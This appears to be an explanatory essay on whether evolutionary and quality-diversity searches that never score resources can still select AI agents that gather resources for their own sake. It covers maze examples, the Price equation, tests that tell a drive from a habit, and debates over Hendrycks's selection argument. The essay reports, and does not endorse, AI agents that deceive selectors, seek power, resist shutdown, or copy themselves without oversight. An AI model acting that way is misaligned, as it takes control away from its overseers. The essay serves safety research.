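# Whether Search Without an Acquisitive Objective Can Select Acquisitive AI Policies

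## Outer search, inner policies and what counts as acquisitive

Engineers build some AI agents by selection. A computer program generates many candidate agents, lets each one act in a simulated world, scores them, and copies the better ones with small random changes, so that scores rise over many rounds. The procedure is modeled on natural selection, which has produced animals that store food and guard territory even though it has no goal of making animals acquisitive. AI safety researchers want to know whether an artificial search can also produce acquisitive agents when its score includes nothing about resources, because an agent that gathers resources for the sake of gathering may keep doing so where nobody wants it to.

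Suppose an evolutionary search scores agents in a maze only by how many locked doors they open, and each door uses up one key. After thousands of rounds, the surviving agents pick up every key in sight, even when they already have enough for the remaining doors. They may value keys, or they may be repeating a movement that used to lead to an open door. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar case with ordinary training instead of evolutionary search, in which an agent rewarded only for opening chests learned to collect as many keys as it could.

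### Policies, fitness and reward

A policy maps what an agent observes to what it does. In the maze, it takes the positions of walls, keys and doors as input and outputs a step in one of four directions. A neural network usually computes the policy, so the policy is specified by a long list of numbers, the network's weights, and changing these numbers changes the agent's behaviour.

The search holds a population of such lists, perhaps a few hundred. In each round it runs every policy in the maze and counts the doors. That count is the policy's fitness, the number the search uses to compare candidates (in biology, fitness means expected reproductive success). The policies with the highest counts become parents. The program makes offspring by randomly altering some of a parent's numbers or by mixing the numbers of two parents, and the offspring replace the weakest candidates. Selection means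 keeping some candidates and dropping others. An outer search is any process that generates candidate agents, scores them and decides which to keep or copy. POET, which produces new environments alongside the agents that solve them, and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type, are both outer searches.

Reward is easy to confuse with fitness. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, reward is a number the agent receives while it acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues formally separate reward from fitness in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward function returns numbers that the agent learns from during its life, while their fitness function takes the agent's complete history and returns one number, which only the search uses. An agent whose weights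 stay fixed throughout its life has a fitness but needs no reward.

Reinforcement learning also selects, in a looser sense. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes it as strengthening or weakening computations within a single network according to the rewards that follow the behaviour they cause. The agent with the chests is therefore relevant to the agents in the maze, even though it did not come from a population of competing agents.

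### Non-acquisitive searches

An outer search is non-acquisitive if its rules for scoring and copying contain no term for the resources an agent holds, and if being copied uses up none of the agent's resources. The maze search meets both conditions because it counts doors regardless of how many keys an agent carries, and copying an agent's list of weights takes nothing from the agent.

Keys still help an agent to open doors, so the search will favour agents that fetch the keys they can use. The definition permits this because a rule against every use of resources would exclude nearly all interesting tasks. If there are three doors, an agent's behaviour needs special explanation only if it fetches a fourth key.

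Anyone can read a scoring function to see whether it rewards resources. A requirement to gather resources in order to be copied is easier to miss, because it usually sits in the rules of the simulated world. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) surveys attempts to evolve digital organisms, which differ on this point. Karl Sims evolved three-dimensional creatures with fitness functions that rewarded particular behaviours, such as moving forward or following a target. The program copied the creatures, so they did not need to gather resources to reproduce. Other researchers, hoping for more open-ended results, wrote no fitness function and let organisms reproduce themselves. In two such systems, Polyworld and Echo, organisms had to find and collect resources to survive and reproduce, even though no code awarded points for doing so.

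Reproduction can also depend only partly on gathering resources. In nature, an organism builds its offspring from materials and energy it has gathered, and Taylor finds this direct link missing even from Polyworld and Echo. Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves into free computer memory, is harder to classify. Its programs gathered no food, but memory was finite, the system deleted older programs when memory filled up, and the programs evolved to copy themselves faster. Whether they used resources to reproduce depends on whether memory space and processing time count as resources.

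Selection pressure can be even harder to see in a population of robots. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) reviews experiments in which a group of robots evolves while it works. Each robot has a genome that determines its controller, and it transmits that genome to other robots, in many set-ups to any that come near. When the robot's time or virtual energy runs out, a new controller made from the genomes it has received takes over. Some of these experiments set no task, and the robots choose among the received genomes at random. Selection still occurs, because robots that meet more of the others spread their genomes more widely. Bredeche and Montanier found that this pressure from the environment was enough to drive evolution toward self-sustaining behaviour. Steyven and colleagues found that changing the availability and value of energy resources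 led to a range of behaviours. A reader who inspected only the objective function in the experiments without a task might miss the selection pressure behind the robots' self-sustaining behaviour.

The condition affects how much we can infer from a given piece of evidence. If organisms in Polyworld have something like hunger, that is evidence that selection can produce a drive, but much weaker evidence that a search would produce one when copying requires no resources, because organisms in Polyworld had to gather food to survive. Natural selection is a limited precedent for the same reason, since animals produce their young from food that they or others had to find.

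### Where acquisitiveness can sit

If a search meets both conditions and its agents still gather every key, they may be acting out of habit, a learned response to a familiar situation. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of a computation that makes a robot grab trash whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of the visual field. A similar computation could make an agent collect keys without representing a collection of keys as something to bring about. The essay contrasts such computations with motivations, which favour whatever actions the agent believes will lead to a given result. However, it uses "motivation" to predict what an AI will do and makes no claim about the AI's internal mechanism. The drive that matters for the key-gatherers is a stronger notion, an internal state or valuation that makes the agent gather more than its present task needs, including where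 gathering brings no benefit.

One can always describe behaviour as if it served a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the goal an observer would infer from a system's behaviour its behavioural objective. They note that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. For the agents in the maze, an observer would infer the goal "collect keys". That description may be accurate without explaining what produces the behaviour.

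Acquisitiveness may instead come from a goal inside the policy. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that does this. Nobody specifies its objective, which is whatever happened to go with good performance during training. When that objective differs from the one the training process used, it is a proxy objective. In their example, a cleaning robot has an acquisitive internal objective, the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. This objective works well as long as the easiest dust to get is on the floor, and badly once the robot discovers the soil in a potted plant. A drive does not strictly require a mesa-optimizer, since a simple internal signal that biases every choice toward keys would also be enough. Hubinger and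 colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for a coherent objective.

The remaining possibility concerns agents that learn during their lives. Here the outer search may leave the policy alone and vary the reward function from which the agent learns. Singh and colleagues describe two nested searches. Within a lifetime, an agent *A* in an environment *E* learns to collect as much reward as it can under a reward function *r*, and this produces a history *h*. Across lifetimes, the outer search looks for the reward function whose learners achieve the highest fitness *F* on average:

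$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

*P* is the range of environments the agent may be placed in. The formula does not require *r* to resemble *F*. In the maze, *F* would count opened doors, while the winning reward function might also give a small reward for each key, because agents that get this reward learn to open doors sooner. Those agents would inherit a preference for keys, but each would have to learn how to find them in its own maze.

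With this location, unlike the others, an agent that loses everything it has learned but keeps its reward function will learn to gather keys again.

### Telling a drive from a habit

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with laboratory animals. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* counts behaviour as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about and the animal desires that outcome when it chooses. Habits need not meet either criterion. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) defines them as associations between a stimulus and a response that form through long training with reward.

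*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two experiments that separate the cases. In a devaluation experiment, an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have its fill of one of these and watches which action it still performs. An animal that acts for the sake of the outcome neglects the action for the food it no longer wants. In a contingency degradation experiment, pressing a lever first brings a pellet, and later pellets arrive whether or not the animal presses. Animals that have learned the effect of pressing then press less.

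Keys open doors in the maze, so an agent that gathers keys might value the keys themselves or the doors they open. It takes more than one test to find out why the agent gathers them.

An obvious test is a maze where extra keys are useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) works out, for keys and chests, which mazes can reveal a difference between goals. If the goal rewards only chests, keys are valuable only as a means of opening them. If a proxy goal also rewards keys, it becomes worthwhile to make long detours for them and to collect more keys than there are chests within reach. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour, because the agent should collect keys and open chests under either one. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the best behaviour usually differs. An agent that can see the whole of that second maze and still goes after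 a fourth key is not treating keys purely as a means to chests. But it might have either a drive or a habit, because a habit also persists when it is no longer useful.

An experimenter can distinguish a habit of stepping toward visible keys from a drive for keys by changing how the agent obtains them. Suppose keys drop from a dispenser when the agent presses a switch, instead of lying on the floor. Nothing would trigger the habit, but an agent that values keys and knows what the switch does will press it. An equally informative test makes reaching for keys counterproductive. Molinero and colleagues describe a form of contingency degradation in which responding prevents the reward from arriving. In the maze, touching a key on the floor could cancel the delivery of two others. An agent with a drive for keys should learn of the change and leave the key alone, while a habitual agent would keep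 reaching for it.

In the last test, for satiety, the experimenter gives the agent a large stock of keys to see whether it stops gathering, then takes some away to see whether it starts again. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive theory Singh and colleagues summarise. Hull held that a bodily deficit, such as a lack of food, produces a primary drive, which triggers behaviour that reduces the deficit. Designers have copied this in artificial agents that monitor their fuel or power level and respond when it reaches a threshold. If the agent gathers more keys when its stock is low and fewer when it is high, regardless of the number of doors, that is good evidence of an internal state like Hull's drive.

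Gathering that never stops is harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues also list the findings that made psychologists doubt Hull's theory: animals eat food that meets no bodily need, animals that lack nothing work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain, and hungry rats sometimes explore a new space before they eat. A drive need not have a satiety point, so this test is better evidence of what form a drive takes than of whether one exists.

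| What lies behind the gathering | No doors left to open | Keys available only by a new means | Large stock of keys in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys as a means to doors | Stops | Uses the new means while doors remain | Stops if the stock covers the doors |
| Habit | Continues | Fails, or repeats the old movement | Continues |
| Drive with satiety | Continues up to a certain stock | Uses the new means | Stops, and resumes when the stock falls |
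| Drive without satiety | Continues | Uses the new means | Continues |

Real results will be less tidy than these rows. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions look like habits when a devaluation does not take hold. The equivalent error with a neural network would be to make keys worthless only in the scoring code, where the policy cannot see the change, and then report that the policy ignored it. The change has to appear in the agent's observations. Contingency tests can also fail. Molinero and colleagues report in their paper's title that the test failed to detect habits in people.

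An agent may also fail with the dispenser because it cannot work a switch, however much it values keys. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish an ability, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, what it does when its abilities are intact. A drive is a disposition, so before treating a failure as evidence of a habit, it would be sensible to check that the same agent presses switches when pressing opens a door.

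Artificial agents have one advantage over rats as test subjects. As Schulz and Scheuber note, an experimenter can copy a trained machine exactly, then put one copy through the change and not the other. Because a learner may choose partly at random, they compare repeated runs rather than single ones. The experimenter can also freeze the weights, which is wise for most of these tests. An agent that keeps learning may drop an old habit and pick up a new one by trial and error, and after enough trials its behavior looks the same as that of an agent that used its goal to find new means at once.

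A test of whether acquisitive behavior comes from an inherited reward function should let the agent's weights keep changing. Singh and colleagues point out that a stimulus that became rewarding only because it predicted something else, as keys might predict doors, stops being rewarding unless the two continue to occur together. An inherited reward doesn't depend on that pairing. So one can let the agent live for a long time in a maze with keys but no doors. Its liking for keys should fade if it was merely learned, but not if the outer search built it into the reward function.

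## The argument from natural selection and its critics

People who fear that AI will seek power often reason by analogy with animals, and a common reply is that AI did not evolve by natural selection as animals did. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, gave this reply in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and apply it in pursuit of a goal, but that it does not supply the goal. Animals try to survive because natural selection gave them a survival instinct. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors dominate others, so people tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. Zador and LeCun conclude that because AI systems did not go through natural selection and had no need of a survival instinct, their intelligence can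 serve whatever goals people set.

This reassurance no longer applies if engineers make an AI by evolutionary search, because that AI has gone through a kind of selection. That doesn't mean the AI will have an animal's drives. Zador and LeCun themselves note that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. If the drive to dominate depends on what selection favours, even within one species, then anyone who expects acquisitive agents from a search that scores them by how many doors they open has to explain why that score would favour acquisition.

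### The argument step by step

The explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an outer search copies a policy depends only on how the policy's behaviour affects its score.
2. In many environments, policies that gather resources score higher, even though the score does not count resources.
3. A general drive to gather is a cheap way to produce useful gathering, because it takes fewer changes to a policy than a separate rule for each situation in which gathering pays.
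4. Therefore, a search that runs across many environments will tend to produce policies with a general drive to gather.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. If one agent fetches keys only to open doors and another values keys for their own sake, the search treats them alike as long as they open the same number of doors. The search therefore can't screen out the second agent, but it doesn't favor that agent either.

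Premise 2 is a claim about environments, and it resembles the better-known idea of instrumental convergence, developed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. On that view, resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so a capable agent will pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich separate this from the argument about selection, since instrumental convergence would apply even to an AI that had not evolved. The resulting agents would also behave differently, because an agent that gathers keys only as a means stops when it has enough, while an agent with a drive to gather them may not.

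This difference creates a problem for premise 3. If a policy can already determine when keys are useful, a drive for keys adds nothing to its score. A drive helps only policies that cannot determine this, or can do so only with difficulty. A small network might easily learn to approach any key in view. Approaching a key only when the agent holds fewer keys than there are doors would require the network to keep two counts and compare them. Whether selection favors the simpler rule depends on the network, on how mutations change it, and on how much time the agent wastes on useless keys.

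### How a trait spreads when the score leaves it out

Biologists use an equation due to George Price to describe how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It contains nothing about genes, so it also applies to a population of policies. Let $z_i$ be the amount of some trait in policy $i$, such as the fraction of visible keys it goes after. Let $w_i$ be the number of copies the policy leaves, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the average difference in the trait between those copies and their parent. With bars for averages over the population, the equation is

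$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

Each copy has its parent's trait value plus any change from copying, so the average in the new generation is $\mathrm{E}[w_i(z_i + \Delta z_i)]/\bar w$. Subtracting the old average $\bar z$ and substituting $\mathrm{E}(w_i z_i) = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \bar w \bar z$ gives the equation. The covariance is positive when policies with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second term covers changes from copying, such as mutations that tend to weaken the trait.

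Suppose four policies go after 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the keys they see, and open 1, 2, 2 and 3 doors respectively. The program makes one exact copy of a policy for each door it opened. The covariance between the tendency to go after keys and the number of copies is 0.15, and the average number of copies is 2, so the average tendency rises by 0.15/2 = 0.075, from 0.5 to 0.575. Averaging over the eight copies gives the same result, since one has the value 0.2, two have 0.4, two have 0.6 and three have 0.8. The tendency to go after keys increased even though the program counted only doors, because policies that went after more keys tended to open more doors.

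The same program can also reduce the tendency. If keys are plentiful and time is short, the policy most inclined to gather keys may open the fewest doors. With door counts of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the covariance is −0.15 and the average tendency falls to 0.425. Mutations that lowered the tendency by 0.1 in every copy would also more than cancel the gain in the first example.

So far the trait combines useful and useless gathering, and an acquisitive drive concerns the useless part. Call useful gathering $n$ and surplus gathering $s$. Suppose, as an approximation, that each unit of useful gathering adds $b$ to the number of copies and each unit of surplus gathering costs $c$ in wasted time, so that $w = a + bn - cs$. Then

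$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, s) = b\,\mathrm{Cov}(n, s) - c\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

Selection increases surplus gathering when the first term on the right is larger than the second. For this to happen, useful gathering must raise the score (premise 2), and policies that do more useful gathering must also do more surplus gathering. The second condition would hold if a single general drive caused both, as premise 3 supposes. If the two kinds of gathering rise together one for one, surplus gathering spreads whenever $b$ is larger than $c$.

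The association between gathering useful keys and gathering surplus ones may not last, so a drive to gather keys can spread early in a search and disappear later. Once a mutation produces a policy that fetches every useful key and ignores the rest, that policy avoids the penalty $c$ on each surplus key and is copied more often than the others. Surplus gathering then declines, unless $c$ is zero or the search rarely finds such a mutation.

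The Price equation is also an identity that holds for any trait, so it gives the same result whether $z$ measures how much an agent internally values keys or the strength of a reflex that sends it toward them. It shows that acquisitiveness can spread among agents even when the score doesn't include resources, but it cannot show that the spreading trait is a drive.

### Hendrycks on selection among AI systems

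In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies evolutionary reasoning to the whole AI industry. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three. Agents will vary because companies, armies and private users will want different ones. New agents will resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions and reuse architectures, datasets and training environments, even when they train a system from scratch. The agents that do best will spread faster because people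 will copy or imitate them. He adds that resemblance does not require reproduction, because the Price equation requires only some similarity between one iteration and the next.

Hendrycks then explains why selfish agents would do best. Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, and less careful companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An agent with the weaker rule can break the law when doing so would help and nobody would notice, which gives it an advantage even if it rarely does so. Competitors then feel pressure to adopt similar agents. Hendrycks expects the same pressure to favour agents that deceive people, seek power and avoid shutdown, since power and continued operation help an agent achieve its goals. He also notes that a product only has to appear useful to spread. He thinks this could happen quickly because AI generations could take minutes instead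 of decades. He also thinks a few developers who build altruistic agents would not prevent it if other agents outcompeted theirs.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals are selfish in this sense. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human control.

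A definition this broad makes the conclusion easier to reach but weaker as evidence for a drive, because a policy could meet the definition through habit alone. Hendrycks gives reasons to accept premise 2, that acquiring things helps agents to spread, but hardly addresses premise 3, that a general drive is the easiest way to produce the behaviour. Copying also works differently in the industry he describes than in the maze search. A company that profits from an agent can spend the money on running more copies of it, whereas an agent's keys in the maze never provide the resources for copying it.

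### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that selfishness does not follow, because those conditions are minimal and cover very different processes.

They describe the differences using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. One dimension is how closely copies resemble their originals. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes to an individual usually make small differences to its success. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Populations that score high on such dimensions are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Others are marginal, such as human empires, which grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce.

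Boudry and Friederich think that AI development differs from clear cases of natural selection in several ways. Animals inherit mainly from their parents, while AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and older systems, which mixes the lines of descent. Evolution in nature happens mostly through small changes, while engineers can replace an entire design at once. Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. People can predict some effects of a change before making it and, more importantly, they decide which systems to keep.

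Boudry and Friederich's main charge is that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI development meets the minimal definition, which includes deliberate breeding, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it is crucial for predicting which traits will result.

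Boudry and Friederich propose domestication as an alternative model. Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive individuals or keeping them from breeding. Like wild populations, these populations vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but selection works against aggression. Breeders can also select for aggression, as they did with fighting dogs, and an army could do the same with weapons. Boudry and Friederich therefore argue that the traits depend on what the breeders want, and they do not equate "domesticated" with "safe".

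This objection challenges premise 2, because in a domesticated population the selector decides whether acquiring resources helps an individual reproduce. It offers less reassurance about a search that nobody supervises closely. In the maze search, engineers wrote the scoring rule and the program controls all copying, so the agents are fully domesticated. But a dog breeder can stop breeding from a dog that bites, whereas the program counts doors and does not score surplus keys. Domestication works against a trait only if the selector detects it and counts it against the individual. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out AIs that show signs of selfishness or deceit, but an automated search would need a test for those signs in addition to the door count.

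Boudry and Friederich offer a similar answer to the worry that market competition will defeat human intentions. Airlines and nuclear power companies also compete, yet both industries have become much safer because customers, regulators and courts punish accidents. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses and that its developers understand its workings less well, but reply to the second point that breeders successfully selected animals and plants for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked. They also note that crops, including potatoes, sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. This example also supports their opponents, because it shows that breeders can get a harmful trait they never selected for. Such a trait must be noticed before it can be corrected, and surplus gathering by a successful AI agent may be easier to miss than a plane crash.

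An intelligent agent might also work out what its selectors want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent must already be selfish, so the scenario presupposes what natural selection was supposed to explain. For selection to produce this selfishness, they argue, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive without developers responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. Their charge of circularity seems right for the scenario as stated, but it would not apply if a weak acquisitive tendency first spread because it was correlated with high scores, as in the example with the four policies, and agents only later became able to hide it.

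Boudry and Friederich also concede an important part of Hendrycks's case. Animals can "go feral" when they escape human control and choose their own mates. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to develop animal-like agency. Such systems might seek dominance and aggressively resist anyone who tried to switch them off. They add that highly intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Either way, the concession assumes that an AI must obtain computing resources before it can copy itself, so it does not extend to non-acquisitive searches.

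### When copying costs the agent nothing

The most direct objection to the analogy is that an animal can often turn extra food into extra offspring, while an agent in the maze cannot turn extra keys into extra copies. If the agent holds $k$ keys and the maze has $D$ doors, it can open at most

$$\min(k, D)$$

of them. Beyond $D$, each further key adds nothing to the score and takes time to fetch. The objection therefore hits premise 2. Natural selection gives animals an open-ended reason to gather, and the maze search gives agents a reason that runs out.

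A defender of the argument can reply that extra keys stop being useful at different points in different mazes. Suppose each maze is equally likely to have any number of doors from 1 to 10, and an agent must gather its keys before it sees the doors. The fourth key will be useful with probability 0.7, the eighth with probability 0.3, and the eleventh never. If fetching a key takes a quarter as long as opening a door, the policy with the highest average score fetches eight keys every time, which leaves five unused in a maze with three doors. A search whose score and copying rules ignore resources can therefore favour agents that stockpile.

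The reply supports a limited version of premise 2. The range of mazes and the effort of fetching keys limit the size of the stockpile, and an agent that only calculated the odds would gather the same eight keys without valuing them. To find out whether an agent values the keys, an experimenter would have to show it the doors first and then run the earlier tests for a drive.

### Evolution of learners and evolution of policies

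Another objection is that evolution shapes animal behavior indirectly. Animals inherit genes that build a brain, which then learns over a lifetime from experience and from rewards such as the taste of sugar. A search that evolves a network's weights, as in the maze, produces the finished policy directly.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope builds on this difference, mainly to argue against the prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead of their training process, as human capabilities leapt ahead of evolution. He estimates that a brain making two learning updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one small adjustment to the genes, and whatever the individual learned but did not pass on through culture is lost at death. Pope holds that the gap between human values and genetic fitness is an easily predicted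 result of this arrangement, because the brain's training signals do not include genetic fitness. In his view, the gap is no evidence of how an ordinary training run will turn out.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes reaches a related conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. He defines the analogy with evolution by three claims: an automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm, the outer process does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is the AGI and can run without the outer process. Byrnes doubts that all three will be true together. Engineers who imitated birds designed flying machines rather than breeding them, and people invented the learning algorithms in common use. He thinks automated search works best for algorithms that are very complicated but need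 little computation to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms are fairly simple in principle but need a lot of computation. Byrnes prefers to compare engineers to evolution, the code they write to the genome, training to learning within a lifetime, and the trained system to an adult.

Both arguments weaken the support that animals give to premise 3. Animals' general drives may have been an easy solution for evolution because genes could not specify everything an animal would need to do in places its ancestors had never seen, whereas a general reward plus learning would deal with those places. For a search that evolves finished policies, direct rules may be just as easy. We can't tell from animals whether this is so, because evolution did not build them as finished policies.

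The objection is much weaker against searches that resemble evolution, such as Singh and colleagues' search over reward functions, which has the same structure as evolution and lifetime learning. Pope answers that AI developers have little reason to use such a structure on a large scale. He cites a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, and later work that achieved about the same performance after removing almost all of that computation. His argument makes evolved reward functions less likely in leading AI systems, but it does not reduce the chance that an evolved reward function will be acquisitive.

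A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that researchers already evolve parts of learning algorithms, and cited a study in which an evolutionary search found new loss functions, the formulas that a learning algorithm minimises. Byrnes replied that, by his calculation, the search had contributed at most 104 bits of information, while people had written the thousands of lines of code around it. He expects outer searches to go on adjusting parameters within designs that people understand. He may be right about intelligence, but specifying a drive takes far less information. A preference for keys can be a single positive number in a reward function, which a search that only adjusts parameters could easily find. However, people could also read that number and remove it, which would be hard to do with a preference spread across a network's weights.

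Another commenter argued that the two levels need not stay separate, because reinforcement learning shapes a network's large-scale structure roughly as evolution shapes the brain's. If so, ordinary training could also produce a network that keeps learning from its own signals, and premise 3 would again depend on what such training readily produces.

### Fitness as a measurement

The last objection is to speaking as if evolution wanted something. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that evolution is not a person and has no goals. Other writers treat evolution as an optimiser with an objective. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, for example, gives it a utility function something like the number of copies of a gene.

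A farmer who breeds only from the woolliest sheep is selecting for wool. Someone could later calculate the fitness of the genes for thick wool from the number of lambs that inherited them. The result would measure how strongly the farmer had favoured those genes, but it would be odd to say the farmer had been aiming at fitness. If the farmer had preferred thin wool, the genes for thin wool would have had the higher fitness. Natural selection works the same way, except that nobody chooses and the favoured trait can change. Dark peppered moths did better in England's sooty industrial cities, and pale ones did better again after the air became cleaner. Fitness measured the moths' success throughout, even though the colour that selection favoured changed.

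This objection is most damaging to the related argument that evolution aimed at fitness, humans nevertheless want other things, and AIs will likewise want something other than what their training aims at. The argument about acquisitive agents does not require evolution to have an aim. Premise 1 is only that copying depends on the score, and the Price equation applies to whatever covariance exists in each round. Unlike in nature, someone has also written down the criterion for an engineered search, so it is reasonable to say that the engineers want open doors.

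The objection does make premise 2 harder to satisfy. If a search alternates between mazes where keys are scarce and mazes where they are plentiful, surplus gathering may spread in the first kind and decline in the second, like dark colouring in moths. A general drive to gather would have to be beneficial on average across all the mazes. It would also have to compete with policies that gather more when keys are scarce, which do better if the agent can tell the two kinds of maze apart.

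Where gathering consistently helped agents succeed, viewing it as a selected trait gives a reason to expect it to last. Natural selection favoured caring for one's children, and people still do so although few think about genetic fitness. Similarly, agents that a search selected for gathering keys may well keep gathering them in a new maze, even with no doors left to open.

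## What POET, MAP-Elites and novelty search select for

A search that counts opened doors ranks its policies by a single number. Novelty search, MAP-Elites and POET were designed to produce more variety than such a ranking does, so they change which policies are compared and on what criteria. These rules determine whether an agent that gathers more than it needs will be replaced by one that doesn't.

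### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes with dead ends that lead toward the exit. If robots are scored on how close they get to the exit, those that drive into such a dead end score well and a mutant that turns back toward the real route scores worse, so the search can get stuck. Lehman and Stanley removed the exit from the score and instead rewarded robots for ending up where few others had been.

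The algorithm works as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses which features of behaviour to record. In the maze, this is the robot's final position.
2. The program runs every policy in the population and records those features.
3. It gives each policy a novelty score, which is the policy's average distance from the most similar behaviours seen so far.
4. It adds any policy whose novelty exceeds a threshold to a permanent archive, so that later policies earn little by repeating old behaviour.
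5. The most novel policies reproduce, with random changes, and the program returns to step 2.

If $b(x)$ is the recorded behaviour of policy $x$, and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are its $k$ nearest neighbours in the current population and the archive, the novelty score is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\big(b(x),\, b(\mu_i)\big)$$

Suppose four robots stop 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres along a corridor, and $k$ is 2. The robot at 10 metres is 7 and 8 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 7.5. The robot at 2 metres has a novelty of 1. The robot at 10 metres is therefore the most likely to reproduce, even if the exit is at 2 metres.

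In the mazes, this search found robots that could reach the exit, and it did so in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. It also produced two-legged walkers that went farther than those evolved to walk far. Lehman and Stanley explain that a walker can fall over in only so many ways, so once the search has tried them, a walker has to stay upright to do anything new.

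In novelty search, an offspring inherits a genome that specifies its network's connections and weights. The program scores the offspring only on how unusual its behaviour is, and copying the genome takes nothing from the parent. Novelty search is therefore non-acquisitive if the experimenter records only final positions.

Novelty search could still favour gathering keys in a maze with locked doors. Agents without keys can finish only in the first room, and after a few rounds the archive contains so many positions there that finishing in that room gets a low novelty score. Agents with keys can score higher by reaching rooms with no archived positions. The advantage lasts only as long as keys lead to places that are new to the archive.

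### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites reintroduces performance as a selection criterion, but only candidates that behave alike compete. In the method described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), the user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest. For a search over robot bodies, performance might be speed, and the features might be height and weight. A candidate's measured features form its behaviour descriptor. The program divides each feature into intervals to make a grid of cells, such as one for tall, light robots and another for short, heavy ones. Each cell holds at most one robot, called its elite, which is the fastest found so far for that cell.

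The program first generates some random candidates and places them in their cells. After that it repeats one cycle. It picks an elite at random, makes a randomly altered copy, and measures the copy's performance $p'$ and descriptor $b'$. The copy enters the cell for $b'$ if that cell is empty or if

$$p' > P(b')$$

where $P(b')$ is the performance of the present occupant. If the copy wins, the program discards the occupant.

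Because the program picks parents at random, the slowest elite is as likely to be chosen as the fastest. Performance matters only when two candidates belong in the same cell. An elite with no competition in its cell keeps its place for the whole run, even if every other elite outperforms it.

In MAP-Elites, the offspring inherits its parent's genome with random changes. It has to outperform only the occupant of its own cell, and the parent gives up nothing to be copied. Unless the performance measure or the descriptor includes resources, the search meets both conditions for being non-acquisitive. Researchers have since used similar archives for language-model agents.

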